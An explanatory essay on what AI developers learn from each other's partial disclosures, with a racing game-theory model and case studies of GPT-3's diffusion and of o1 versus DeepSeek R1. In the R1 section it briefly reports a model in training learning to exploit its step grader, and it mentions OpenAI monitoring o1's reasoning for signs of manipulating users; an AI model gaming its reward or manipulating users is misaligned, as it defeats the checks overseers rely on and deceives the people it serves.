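# What AI developers learn from each other's disclosures, and how partial disclosure affects racing and cooperation

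## What can pass from one AI developer to another

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete to build the most capable models and keep much of their technical work secret. But they also publish papers, sell access to their models, announce results and hire one another's staff, so some of what each one knows reaches the others. *Partial disclosure* means revealing some of what one knows about a technology while withholding the rest. It may help a rival catch up sooner. It also affects safety, because developers that think they are in a close contest have a reason to skip tests and precautions. A disclosure can strengthen or weaken that belief even when it contains no technical information a rival could use.

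To see why "shared" and "secret" are too coarse as categories, suppose that a developer called Alder finds a way to train a language model to a given level of ability with a quarter of the usual computing power. Alder is invented, and so are its rivals, Birch and Cedar. Alder could reveal any of these things:

- That the method works. This *existence fact*, the bare knowledge that something can be done, contains no instructions. But the next day Birch can justify a search that looked like a gamble the day before, and it can persist through failures that would otherwise have ended the project.
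- How well it works. Knowing the size of the saving, Birch can decide how many people and chips the search deserves, and it can tell when its own attempt has fallen short.
- The *recipe*, meaning the written method: architecture, data, training steps and settings. Birch can start building its own version, though it may need weeks to get it right.
- An *artifact*, a finished thing that others can use or copy, such as code, a dataset or the model's weights (the numbers that a model acquires in training). With the code, Birch can launch a training run. With the weights it can skip training and simply run the model.
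- The skill to run it. An Alder engineer who moves to Birch brings *tacit knowledge*, practical skill that written instructions do not fully convey. Birch can now rescue a training run that it would have had to abandon.
- The failed attempts. A *dead end* is a line of research that someone has tried and found not to work. Birch can cross each one off its own list and move the staff elsewhere.
- The evidence behind the explanation. If Alder shares the experiments that show why the method works, Birch can adapt it to a different kind of model, which neither the recipe nor the weights would teach it to do.
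- Alder's *standing*, or how capable it is compared with its rivals. Birch can do nothing new in the laboratory with this. It can change its plans, though: hurry, give up, look for a partner.

Alder can release some of these without the others. It could publish weights and keep the recipe secret, or warn Birch about a dead end without mentioning what worked. Standing is the hardest to hold back, because almost anything Alder does in public can serve as a *signal*, an observable act or statement from which others draw conclusions about the sender.

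### What a rival learns depends on the rival

Formal models of AI competition have often ignored the differences between the items on this list. Stafford and Trager, in a 2022 model of dangerous technology races, represented shared knowledge as a single amount. Sarita Rosenstock objected in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) that knowledge is not that kind of commodity. She describes it as a body of evidence together with a framework for drawing inferences from it, different "slices" of which communicate different facts.

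Suppose Alder publishes one table of results and nothing else:

| Model size (parameters) | Computing power saved | Gain on mathematics and code | Gain on factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 10% | small | none |
| 10 billion | 40% | moderate | none |
| 100 billion | 75% | large | none |

Birch's researchers believe that training data explain most of the differences between models. From the two right-hand columns, they conclude that Alder has found better examples of worked reasoning, and they start buying some. Cedar's researchers care about how methods behave as models grow, so they focus on the column of savings, which seems to them to reflect a change in the training algorithm. They dropped such a change last year because it saved only a tenth on a small model, and now they reopen the project. One of the two developers may well be wrong. Both can also see that Alder has enough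 chips to experiment at 100 billion parameters, a fact about its standing that Alder perhaps never meant to disclose.

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) found differences of this kind between receivers, in this case AI agents (models that write and run code over many steps). It used the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. The agents received the previous record-holder's program and had to produce the next improvement, with or without hints. Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20% of the human speed-up on average. OpenAI's o3-mini recovered about 40% with pseudocode, an outline of the program in near-code, and 46% at best, when it had pseudocode, a prose description and a short paper together. DeepSeek-R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none, apparently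 because it wrote broken code while trying to follow the hint. Adding prose to the pseudocode usually hurt o3-mini and usually helped R1. The models and percentages are long out of date, but the results show that the same hint can help one receiver and harm another, so a single "amount" of knowledge cannot describe its effect.

People who work with newer agents also get conflicting results. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* describes a 2026 effort to reproduce papers from ICML, a large machine-learning conference. Independent teams disagreed on the results for 242 of the 2,226 papers examined.

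### Knowing how

The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued in the 1940s that knowing *how* to do something differs from knowing *that* something is so. A chess player can recite every maxim of good play and still play badly. Ryle thought that more maxims would not help in the end, because if acting intelligently always meant consulting a rule first, applying that rule well would require another rule, and so on forever. The chemist Michael Polanyi introduced the idea that scientists in particular have tacit knowledge, and the sociologist Harry Collins looked for it in laboratories.

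Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, studied attempts to copy the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at ordinary air pressure. Anyone who had built the simple version could build another in a few days. Collins interviewed members of seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and of five North American laboratories that had passed on the technique. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports. The laboratories that learned to build one did so through visits, telephone calls or staff who moved.

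Part of the trouble was that some scientists deliberately withheld information. A member of the laboratory that invented the laser told Collins that a published article is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Some scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, knowing that visitors would not think to ask about the details that mattered.

The inventors could not have fixed the other part by being generous, because they did not fully understand their own machine. One physicist held four theories of how it worked, and they contradicted each other. One laser worked because of a property of its transformer that people then thought insignificant. For another model, the source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. One laboratory found the shapes impossible to make.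 A second British laboratory filed them roughly from templates, and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both of those lasers worked, so the precision was unnecessary, but laboratories could learn this only by trying.

Collins did not claim that copying the laser from a written description was impossible in principle. A later article on the laser included scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, but an American laboratory that set out to follow it began by telephoning its authors. Delays can also be much longer than they were with the laser. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) describes a Russian measurement of sapphire crystals that Western laboratories took about twenty years to repeat, and he attributes at least part of the delay to tacit knowledge.

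### When code runs and agents do the trial and error

Software ought to weaken this protection, because a program carries out its own instructions and takes no manual skill to run. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested this by asking four AI agents to reproduce one central result from each of 100 recent machine-learning papers. The best agent succeeded on 41% of the papers released with code, data and weights. The best rate was 27% without the weights and 15% without the code. A recipe alone is therefore still much less useful than an artifact for reproducing a result.

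It would be a mistake to read the remaining failures as secrets that stayed safe. Failed attempts used on average only 29% of the computing time allowed, and in the most common agent error the agent rebuilt the method without checking any part of it against the paper's own numbers. That is carelessness, and a better agent may have less of it. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of cost, and they gave each agent one try per paper at about $12 a try. A well-funded rival would use the strongest model it had and try a hundred times. (One thing does flatter the agents: they may have met some of the released code in training.)

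The AI company Prime Intellect came close to testing how far a rival can get when it knows only that a better method exists. In its *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, 18 models worked on the optimizer track of the nanoGPT speedrun, which aims to reach a target in the fewest training steps. The agents had the baseline program, eight graphics processors and no internet access, and they knew that a better method existed. The baseline took 3,290 steps and the human record was 2,600. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726 in 8.7 days, closing 82% of the gap, while GPT-5.5 closed 8%.

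The winning ideas all resembled published ones, which the models could have absorbed in training, so the agents had more to go on than the knowledge that a breakthrough existed. Real rivals do too, because their researchers have read the same literature. This caveat matters only for breakthroughs unlike anything in print, which seem to be a small part of ordinary progress. METR (2026), a research group that measures AI capabilities, sorted the records in the speedrun's main track by where their ideas came from. Training there had become 31 times faster in under two years. Ideas imported directly from elsewhere contributed a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas 3.0, and ideas invented in the contest 1.6.

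Cost is the more serious limit. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes an earlier trial in which two agents made about 10,000 training runs of a small model in two weeks. No developer can afford to do that with a full-sized frontier model, and METR warns that results from small models may not carry over to large ones. Some do carry over. Muon, a training algorithm that came out of the speedrun, was later used in training the large Chinese model Kimi K2.

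Even the skill of filling gaps in a recipe now looks like something a model can learn. Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) note in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* that a paper "lossily compresses" the research behind it, so anyone replicating it must infer the missing details. They trained a small model on 242 replication tasks and had it direct a coding agent built on GPT-5.5. On tasks from scientific fields outside the small model's training, the two together scored on average 6% better than Claude Opus 4.8 and 8% better than the GPT-5.5 agent alone. An AI system did the scoring, though human experts broadly agreed with it. If this holds up, some tacit knowledge, unlike that of an experienced laser builder, can be stored in a file of weights that a laboratory can copy in minutes.

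AI agents have made slower progress on research judgment. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers, six days and thousands of dollars, then asked the papers' authors to grade the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the graders rejected both of the agents' papers, in part because the agents could not abandon failing approaches. Prime Intellect's weaker models similarly treated their own programming errors as proof that an idea was bad. Kirgis and colleagues tested only two research questions, using Opus 4.8 with GPT-5.6 Sol as a check. They plan to repeat the exercise with Fable 5, which did much better than either model in the speedrun.

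The division of labor looks similar inside the leading developers. Beatrice Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that Claude writes more than 80% of the code merged at Anthropic, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes agents that hand hours of work to other agents. Salunkhe and colleagues note that researchers at both Anthropic and OpenAI still decide for themselves which results to trust. Tacit knowledge therefore probably still protects a developer where each trial is very expensive, or where the hard part is knowing which failures to believe. If a rival can test an idea cheaply on a small model, knowing that it works and having a good agent may reduce the discoverer's lead to days. A record of failed attempts may stay valuable longer than the recipe does because, as METR points out, such attempts do not appear in the public record.

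### The race

Whether Alder should want Birch to know any of this depends on what they are competing for. In a *race*, developers compete to reach a technology first, and they sacrifice safety for speed or raise a risk that all of them share. The simplest version has two developers, who each choose to be careful or go fast. Say the prize for coming first is worth 10. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning, so its expected prize is worth 5. If only one goes fast, it wins. Each developer that goes fast also imposes an expected harm of 3 on both itself and the other. In the table, the first number in each cell is Alder's payoff and the second is Birch's.

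| | Birch is careful | Birch goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| Alder is careful | 5, 5 | −3, 7 |
| Alder goes fast | 7, −3 | −1, −1 |

Alder does better by going fast whatever Birch does, and the same is true for Birch. An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. The only equilibrium here is for both to go fast, although both would be better off if both were careful.

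Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Rosenstock cites a 2019 argument by Askell and colleagues that responsible AI development takes this form whenever caution takes extra resources. The result depends on the assumptions that the developers choose once and at the same moment, that speed alone decides who wins, that each knows all the numbers, and that the harm affects both. Disclosure can change several of these conditions. Suppose Birch learns that Alder is so far ahead that Birch would lose even if it were reckless. Going fast now brings Birch −3 and being careful brings it 0, so it slows down, which lets Alder be careful too, even though Alder has shared no technology. If Alder had shared its methods instead, the contest would be close again and the table above would apply. A boast that left Birch thinking it was only just behind could start an unnecessary race.

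To understand the effect of a disclosure, we need to know what the developer revealed, what it withheld, what others inferred, and what rivals then did. Collins could answer all four questions for the TEA laser. A Canadian defense laboratory first ran the device in early 1968 and kept it secret for two years. In January 1970, British physicists learned from a short note in *New Scientist* that the laser worked, but not how to build one. They could infer that the experts who had called the principle unworkable were wrong. Eighteen months later, seven British laboratories had built one or were trying to, and most of them did not cooperate with each other. The exception was a government laboratory well ahead of the rest. Collins concluded that it helped the others because it had the least to fear from them.

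## GPT-3: publishing the method but not the model

In May 2020, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) described a language model called GPT-3. The 75-page paper gave most of the method for building the model, but OpenAI did not release the model itself. OpenAI's rivals still had far more information than the British laser builders had.

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge amount of text. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, or weights, about ten times as many as any earlier model of its type. Given a few examples of a task in its input, it could often do the task without special training. On LAMBADA, which tests guessing the last word of a passage, it got 86.4% right, against 68% for the best earlier system. Other researchers had recently cited slow progress on the same test to argue that making models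 ever bigger was "not the path forward".

This showed that scaling up a model improves its performance. Brown and colleagues also trained seven smaller versions, starting at 125 million parameters, and scores on most tasks rose fairly smoothly with size. A rival could therefore expect a model larger than GPT-3 to be better still.

| | What OpenAI published | What it withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Results | Scores for eight model sizes on dozens of tests, including the failures | Little of importance |
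| Architecture and size | The design of its predecessor GPT-2 with one change, and the dimensions of every model | Details of that change |
| Training data | Five sources, the size of each, its share of the mix and the filtering method | The finished dataset, and the contents of two collections of books |
| Training settings | Batch size, learning rate and other settings | The training code |
| Computing power | The total number of operations and the type of chip | The software that divided the model among chips |
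| The model | Use through an online service, from summer 2020 | The weights |

From these numbers, a rival could calculate how much computation GPT-3's training took, then use the price of chips to work out what it cost. Training a model of this kind takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. Two are a multiplication and an addition when the model processes the token, and the other four are used to correct the parameters. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, so the total was 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.15 × 10²³ operations.

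Brown and colleagues also acknowledged that a bug had left some test material in the training data and that retraining the model would have cost too much. They wrote much less about engineering. The model was too large for one chip, and they explained in a single sentence how OpenAI had divided it among many.

### Seven months or two years

In *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, finished in late 2022, Ben Cottier of the think tank Rethink Priorities studied what other developers did with this information. He examined nine models, including GPT-3. Seven met his definition of "GPT-3-like", which required a similar design and at least 10²³ training operations. The other two were weaker. He spent about 500 hours reading published documents and interviewing or emailing about 30 experts, of whom about 17 had worked on large language models. Many of his figures are informed guesses,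 and he thought each range below was 90% likely to contain the true value.

Cottier distinguished several ways a second developer can acquire a model. *Replication* means training a new model from scratch with an identical architecture and scoring within 2% of the original on the same tests. In *incremental research*, a developer makes a small change to a known method and gets something comparable or better. *Open publication* means the original developer releases the artifact to the public or lets someone else do so.

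Most developers that followed OpenAI did not try to copy GPT-3. Cottier found nine GPT-3-like models that came from incremental research before anyone completed a replication. DeepMind's Gopher, for example, was larger, and the Israeli startup AI21 Labs gave its model a bigger vocabulary. Researchers get less credit for a plain copy than for a model with something new, so counting only copies leaves out most of those who learned from GPT-3. No developer made the weights of any of these nine models widely available.

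DeepMind had a better model than GPT-3 seven months after OpenAI's paper. Meta published OPT-175B, which Cottier counted as equally good and which outside researchers could obtain, 23 months after the paper. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first period ends when DeepMind finished training and the second when Meta published. Cottier's dates, some of them estimates, allow a fairer comparison.

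| Model | Developer | Training finished | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | October 2019 | May 2020 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2020 | December 2021 |
| PaLM | Google | November 2021 | April 2022 |
| OPT-175B | Meta | January 2022 | May 2022 |

DeepMind was about 14 months behind OpenAI, and Meta about 27, measured from the end of one training run to the end of the next. Measured from publication to publication, the gaps were roughly 18 and 23 months. The choice of measure matters for racing because developers respond to what they know about each other. For a year after DeepMind trained a better model than GPT-3, OpenAI could not have learned this from anything DeepMind published. OpenAI may have heard anyway. People at leading developers told Cottier that news of unpublished models sometimes leaks.

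The 23 months may also be too short. In *OPT* (2022), Meta's researchers wrote that they wanted to match GPT-3 "roughly" while using newer practices in data collection and training. Their model, OPT-175B, scored about 2% lower than GPT-3 on the 14 tests that Cottier could compare, which put it just inside his limit. People who used both models complained that OPT-175B was much worse in practice. In January 2023 Cottier added a note that OPT-175B was very likely significantly less capable than GPT-3, and wrote that he would probably no longer call it a successful replication. OPT-175B was also not fully open, because researchers had to apply to Meta for the weights.

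### Money, skill and motive

Cottier judged computing power to be the main obstacle. He estimated the cost of GPT-3's final training run at $12 million (range $5 million to $33 million), or $49 million with all the preliminary experiments. His figures for OPT-175B were $1.7 million and $6 million. Most of the saving came from newer chips, which were up to six times as efficient. He estimated that computing cost about 16 times as much as salaries in an average project of this kind.

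Skill came next, and money could partly make up for a lack of it. Cottier thought that in 2022 only the best three to seven laboratories could have replicated GPT-3 with $2 million of computing power. With $10 million, a team of about four people with two years' combined experience of large models might have managed it, because they could have afforded failed runs and wasted chip time.

EleutherAI's work shows how much a volunteer group without a budget or a famous laboratory could build from a published method. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) recount in *EleutherAI* how hobbyists and software engineers gathered on the chat platform Discord in July 2020 to build a public version of GPT-3. They assembled the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of text, and released a series of models, the largest of which, GPT-NeoX-20B, had 20 billion parameters. The cloud company CoreWeave gave them the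 computing power. They lacked the resources to search for good training settings at that size, so they based theirs on GPT-3's.

EleutherAI also did its research in public. Phang and colleagues found that the informal setting encouraged people to share negative results, but that volunteers lost interest and outsiders could take ideas without giving credit. EleutherAI never trained a model as large as GPT-3. Sid Black, the main contributor to GPT-NeoX-20B, thought there was a 40–50% chance that the team had the skill to do so and lacked only the chips. Cottier suspected this was overconfident, because teams usually run into unforeseen problems when they first train a much larger model.

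Meanwhile, other companies were supplying details missing from OpenAI's paper. The chipmaker Nvidia had released Megatron-LM, free software for training large models, and in 2021 its researchers and others explained how to divide a model among thousands of chips, which OpenAI had covered in one sentence. EleutherAI, Meta and AI21 Labs all used the software. Meta also trained OPT-175B partly on text from the Pile. Cottier calls this process a *diffusion cascade*. As tools, datasets and smaller models spread, the original model becomes easier to reproduce, even if its owner releases nothing more.

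The 23 months, however, reflect willingness as well as difficulty, since some groups could have copied GPT-3 sooner and chose not to. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, told Cottier that Google clearly had the resources to build a model of that size even before OpenAI did, but she was unsure whether it would have been a priority. Google and DeepMind had little reason to make an exact copy and even less reason to release one. The 23 months therefore include the time before a company with enough money wanted an open copy, and nobody can say how much of the delay was due to OpenAI withholding the weights.

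The record also omits unannounced models. Several researchers who worked on GPT-3 left to found Anthropic and took their tacit knowledge with them. One reader of Cottier's study guessed that Anthropic had an internal model as good as GPT-3 by the middle of 2021.

### The news and the recipe

According to Cottier, OpenAI's leading rivals, DeepMind and Google, already had the engineers, data and chips. They lacked only the insight they took from OpenAI, which was how useful very large language models were and how predictable the benefits of scale were. Geoffrey Irving, who worked on Gopher, told him that DeepMind had begun scaling up its language models before OpenAI's paper, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push".

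DeepMind and Google could read GPT-3's published method on the same day, yet DeepMind took seven months to train a model better than GPT-3 and Google took about 18. The published method cannot explain that difference. Cottier attributes it to DeepMind already following this line of research more closely.

Public interest followed a similar pattern. OpenAI tried to avoid hype in the paper and skipped its usual blog post, and for about six weeks web searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1–2% of their later peak. Searches rose sharply in July 2020, when people with access to the online service began posting examples of the model writing working code. GPT-3's existence had been public since May, but far more people took notice once they could see what it could do. Cottier considers publicity the most important factor in speeding up the development of similar models, ahead of donated computing power and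 open tools.

Cottier estimates that knowing about GPT-3 brought forward DeepMind's and Google's work by six months, with a range of one to 18 months. He first extrapolated the growth of training runs before 2020 and consulted one researcher, which suggested that GPT-3 had arrived 11 months earlier than expected. He then lowered the figure because Turc had not found GPT-3 surprising and because interest in language models was already growing. The estimate is little more than a careful guess, and Cottier could not separate the effects of inside knowledge, the paper and the later excitement.

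His estimates for the recipe are smaller. Publishing the training settings saved a replicator about 8% of its computing costs (range 1% to 20%), or about $440,000 in the case of OPT-175B. It saved EleutherAI two weeks to a month, depending on which of his estimates one uses. He also estimates that the lack of open training code delayed EleutherAI by about two months and Meta by two weeks, and that the lack of ready-made data delayed EleutherAI by another four weeks.

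These numbers suggest that the news mattered more than the recipe to the strongest rivals, while EleutherAI, which already wanted to build a GPT-3, gained mainly from the recipe. But the evidence can't fully separate the two effects, because every developer in the nine case studies published its architecture and settings along with the news. OpenAI had also revealed part of the news in a January 2020 paper on "scaling laws", which showed that models' prediction errors fall steadily as size, data and computing power grow.

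GPT-3 is also unusual because its recipe added little to the knowledge that such a model existed and worked. OpenAI had taken a published design, GPT-2, and made it more than a hundred times bigger. A competent laboratory that learned only that this worked, and at what size, already knew most of what to do. Withholding the recipe might protect a breakthrough for much longer if it depended on a trick that nobody could guess.

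The published method also contained an unnoticed error. In March 2022 DeepMind researchers showed that models like GPT-3 were too large for the amount of text they were trained on. By their formula, a model with about 15 billion parameters could match GPT-3 if it were trained on about 1.2 trillion tokens. This would take 1.05 × 10²³ operations, a third of what OpenAI had used. Meta had just finished training a copy of GPT-3 with the full 175 billion parameters. A developer that copies the leader's settings avoids the work of searching for its own, but it may miss better ones.

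### Holding back the news

OpenAI and DeepMind both waited to disclose models they had already trained. Cottier estimates that OpenAI could have published four months earlier than it did, and DeepMind nine months earlier. He thinks both companies waited partly to delay wide access to a powerful model. One OpenAI employee told the researcher Toby Shevlane that the wait was nerve-racking because another laboratory might have published first.

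Cottier believes that both delays probably slowed other developers significantly, though he gives no figure. If a rival is waiting for news that a method works, a four-month delay can postpone its start by at most four months, and by less if it hears a rumor or makes the discovery itself. Cottier also doubts that OpenAI was in much danger of being beaten to publication, because without its papers another six months might have passed before anyone else built such a model or discovered the scaling laws. If so, OpenAI could have waited longer with little risk of losing priority.

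### From a full recipe to a list of scores

Cottier predicted, with 70% confidence, that the three leading developers would publish less in future. OpenAI did so within months. Its technical report on GPT-4, in March 2023, contained extensive test results but omitted the model's size, architecture details, hardware, computing power, dataset makeup and training method. Of the items in the middle column of the GPT-3 table, OpenAI still provided little more than the results and the online service. A rival could no longer multiply parameters by tokens to work out how much computing power OpenAI had used.

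OpenAI gave two reasons in the report, competition and safety. Its chief scientist at the time, Ilya Sutskever, told *The Verge* that competition was the more pressing reason, although he expected safety to become more important. When OpenAI announced its o1 reasoning model in 2024, it again published results without describing how to reproduce them.

Google moved in the same direction. Researchers told the *Financial Times* in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish and had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues had already noted in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, had said the industry's habit of publishing openly might need to end. They also cite Anthropic's statement that the company rarely publishes work on capabilities because it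 does not want to speed up AI progress.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academics at Stanford and other universities compile, scores developers out of 100 for what they disclose about their models and their business. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in the December 2025 edition. Part of the fall may reflect new questions and a different set of companies. Scores also varied widely between developers, with IBM at 95 and xAI and Midjourney at 14. Training data and computing power were among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

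Even developers that release their weights often keep their data secret. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes fully open models as much rarer than models with only open weights. Copyright gives developers another reason for caution. EleutherAI no longer offers the Pile for direct download because of copyright problems.

### Who should get what

The safety argument for publishing less is partly about racing. Wasil and colleagues imagine a field of 20 developers, all within three months of the leader. Each would feel pressure to cut back on safety, and the least cautious might well win the race. If the leaders keep their methods to themselves, fewer developers can keep up and the leaders have more time for precautions. Secrecy, unlike publication, can also be reversed if it proves to be a mistake.

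This works only if the leaders are the careful ones, as Wasil and colleagues acknowledge. EleutherAI's *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) argued that the usual fear of public release was misplaced, because the companies and governments rich enough to train large models were far more likely than a random individual to do large-scale harm with them. EleutherAI's researchers wanted ethics and alignment researchers to have a model they could study, and they accepted that releasing one might speed up capabilities work. Meta's researchers likewise complained in *OPT* that restricted access had kept outsiders from studying how and why such models work. Some critics now want developers to open their frontier research again.

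The two sides disagree less than it seems, because outside researchers and rival developers need different things. Outside researchers need a model's weights to examine its inner workings, and the weights also let them adapt the model freely and run it as often as they like. Cottier expected the release of OPT-175B and similar models to at least double the amount of research on how such models behave and how best to prompt and adapt them. He did not expect it to help Google or DeepMind much, since they had already built better models and their progress depended on chips and talent. Weights can still help someone misuse a model, so this does not settle whether to release them. But by publishing GPT-3's method without its weights in 2020, OpenAI gave its strongest rivals information they could use while withholding what independent researchers most needed.

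Withholding the method, the practice since GPT-4, has a different weakness. It should slow rivals down, but leading developers still announce their results as prominently as they can, because good results attract customers, investors and staff. If Cottier is right that publicity did more than anything else to speed up GPT-3's imitators, these developers are still releasing the information most likely to make a rival hurry. A competitor can see from record scores that it is behind, but the scores don't help it catch up safely.

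## OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1: learning from an announcement and from a model's answers

In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a language model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI disclosed much less about o1 than it had about GPT-3. Its blog post *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gives test scores, two graphs and some samples of the model's reasoning, but does not explain how to train such a model. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which scored about as well as o1 on mathematics, and published the model's weights and most of its training method.

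DeepSeek caught up in four months. It may have learned only from OpenAI's announcement of o1, but OpenAI was also selling access to o1, so a rival could have collected the model's answers and trained on them. Outsiders find it hard to tell these two ways of learning apart.

### A result without a recipe

OpenAI's main disclosure was that reinforcement learning can teach a language model to reason. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. OpenAI said o1 had learned this way to correct its own mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones and change its approach when it got stuck.

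The two graphs showed o1's accuracy on AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad. Accuracy rose smoothly with the computing power used in training, and also with the time the model spent thinking about each problem. A rival could therefore expect to get better reasoning by using more computing power in training or when answering. OpenAI also reported that its previous model, GPT-4o, solved 12% of the 2024 problems, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each, and 93% when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000 attempts.

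OpenAI did not publish the training algorithm, the practice problems or the model's size. Apart from the samples in the post, it also hid the model's reasoning and showed users only a summary that the model wrote. The programmer Simon Willison complained in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* that customers had to pay for reasoning text they could not see.

OpenAI said it hid o1's reasoning partly for "competitive advantage" and partly for safety. It hoped to monitor the reasoning for signs that a model was manipulating its user. This monitoring works only if the model can think freely, and OpenAI did not want to show users the unfiltered result.

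### What DeepSeek published

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters that had learned only to predict text. They gave it problems with answers that a program could check, and trained it with an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes 16 attempts at each problem. The program rewards each attempt that reaches the right answer, with some extra credit for correct formatting. GRPO then compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

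advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, ignoring the formatting credit. Each right attempt then gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 fail, the rewards are all equal and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore needs a starting model that can already solve some of the problems by luck.

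DeepSeek trained the first version, R1-Zero, without showing it how to reason. Over 10,400 training steps, its score on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, its attempts grew longer, and it began to go back over its own work. Its output was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English. To make R1, DeepSeek added examples of readable reasoning and further rounds of training.

| | OpenAI on o1 | DeepSeek on R1 |
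|---|---|---|
| Results | Scores and two graphs | Scores at each stage of training |
| Method | A general description | Algorithm, rewards, stages and settings |
| Reasoning text | A few samples, then summaries | The full text |
| Dead ends | None | Two abandoned approaches |
| Weights | Withheld | Free to download |
| Training data | Withheld | Types and amounts, later some samples |
| Code | Withheld | Code for running the model |
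| Cost | Withheld | Published eight months later |

Both abandoned approaches were reasonable guesses at how o1 worked. One used a second model to grade each step of the reasoning. Guo and colleagues found it hard to define a step or judge whether it was correct, and the model in training learned to exploit the grader. The other was Monte Carlo tree search, which DeepMind's AlphaGo had used to explore possible moves in Go. Text can continue in far more ways than a board game, and the search tended to get stuck. The researchers warned that their failures did not prove either method hopeless.

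DeepSeek also reported that early experiments with two smaller models, of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, brought no meaningful improvement on AIME. The gains came only when it moved to models of 32 billion parameters and more. A laboratory that had tested the idea only on small models might have dropped it.

In September 2025 *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), with samples of the training data. Its supplement listed a training cost of $294,000. The January paper had given no figures for cost or hardware, as heise's *Deepseek-R1* noted, so competitors had to guess for eight months. The $294,000 figure assumes that each chip was rented for $2 an hour, and it excludes the experiments on smaller models. It also excludes the base model, which cost about $6 million more according to Scientific American's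 *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, so a rival would have needed far more than $294,000 to make R1 from scratch.

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who refereed the *Nature* paper, told Science News that DeepSeek had "basically showed its hand" (*A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*). But DeepSeek did not release its training code, and the OSAI Index, which rates the openness of AI models, lists R1's original training text as undocumented apart from its length and languages.

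R1 changed what competitors believed as well as what they could build. Heise reported that its performance led to crisis meetings at rival companies and a crash in Nvidia's share price. The Chinese company Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models and cited DeepSeek as a reason. Researchers also adopted R1's training method. Huan Sun of Ohio State University told Scientific American that almost all of that year's work on reinforcement learning in language models might have drawn on R1 in some way. Much of the benefit went to developers with far more chips than DeepSeek.

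### Three explanations for four months

Computing time was a small part of the interval between o1 and R1. The final training runs for R1-Zero and R1 took about 198 and 80 hours, less than 12 days in total. There are three main explanations of how DeepSeek produced R1 so soon after o1.

OpenAI's announcement of o1 may have redirected DeepSeek's effort. The research group Epoch AI, in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), compares such cases to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed soon after the first runner showed it was possible. Several laboratories produced reasoning models within months of o1. Epoch AI has also heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced the approach within about two weeks of the announcement.

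Biology provides an earlier example. Within seven months of DeepMind unveiling AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team built a rival called RoseTTAFold. The team knew the outline of AlphaFold 2's design but not its exact architecture or training method, and RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90%. Evidently, a capable team can achieve most of a system's performance from an outline. But many laboratories would also follow quickly if they had already been close to the same result.

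DeepSeek was certainly close. It had introduced GRPO in a paper on mathematical reasoning in early 2024, months before o1. In November 2024, only two months after OpenAI's announcement, it released a preview of a smaller reasoning model, R1-lite-preview, according to the newsletter article *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*. The base model for R1 came out in December, and its training text ended in July, so DeepSeek was probably building it before anyone outside OpenAI had seen o1. DeepSeek may have spent part of the four months waiting for a base model good enough for the method to work.

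The first two explanations can both be true. Setbacks like DeepSeek's early failures on small models can end a project, and the news about o1 would have been a good reason to continue. Guo and colleagues do not give dates for those failures. If they came before September 2024, knowing that a model like o1 existed may have kept DeepSeek from giving up. If DeepSeek had already moved to larger models and seen gains by then, it learned little that it needed from OpenAI.

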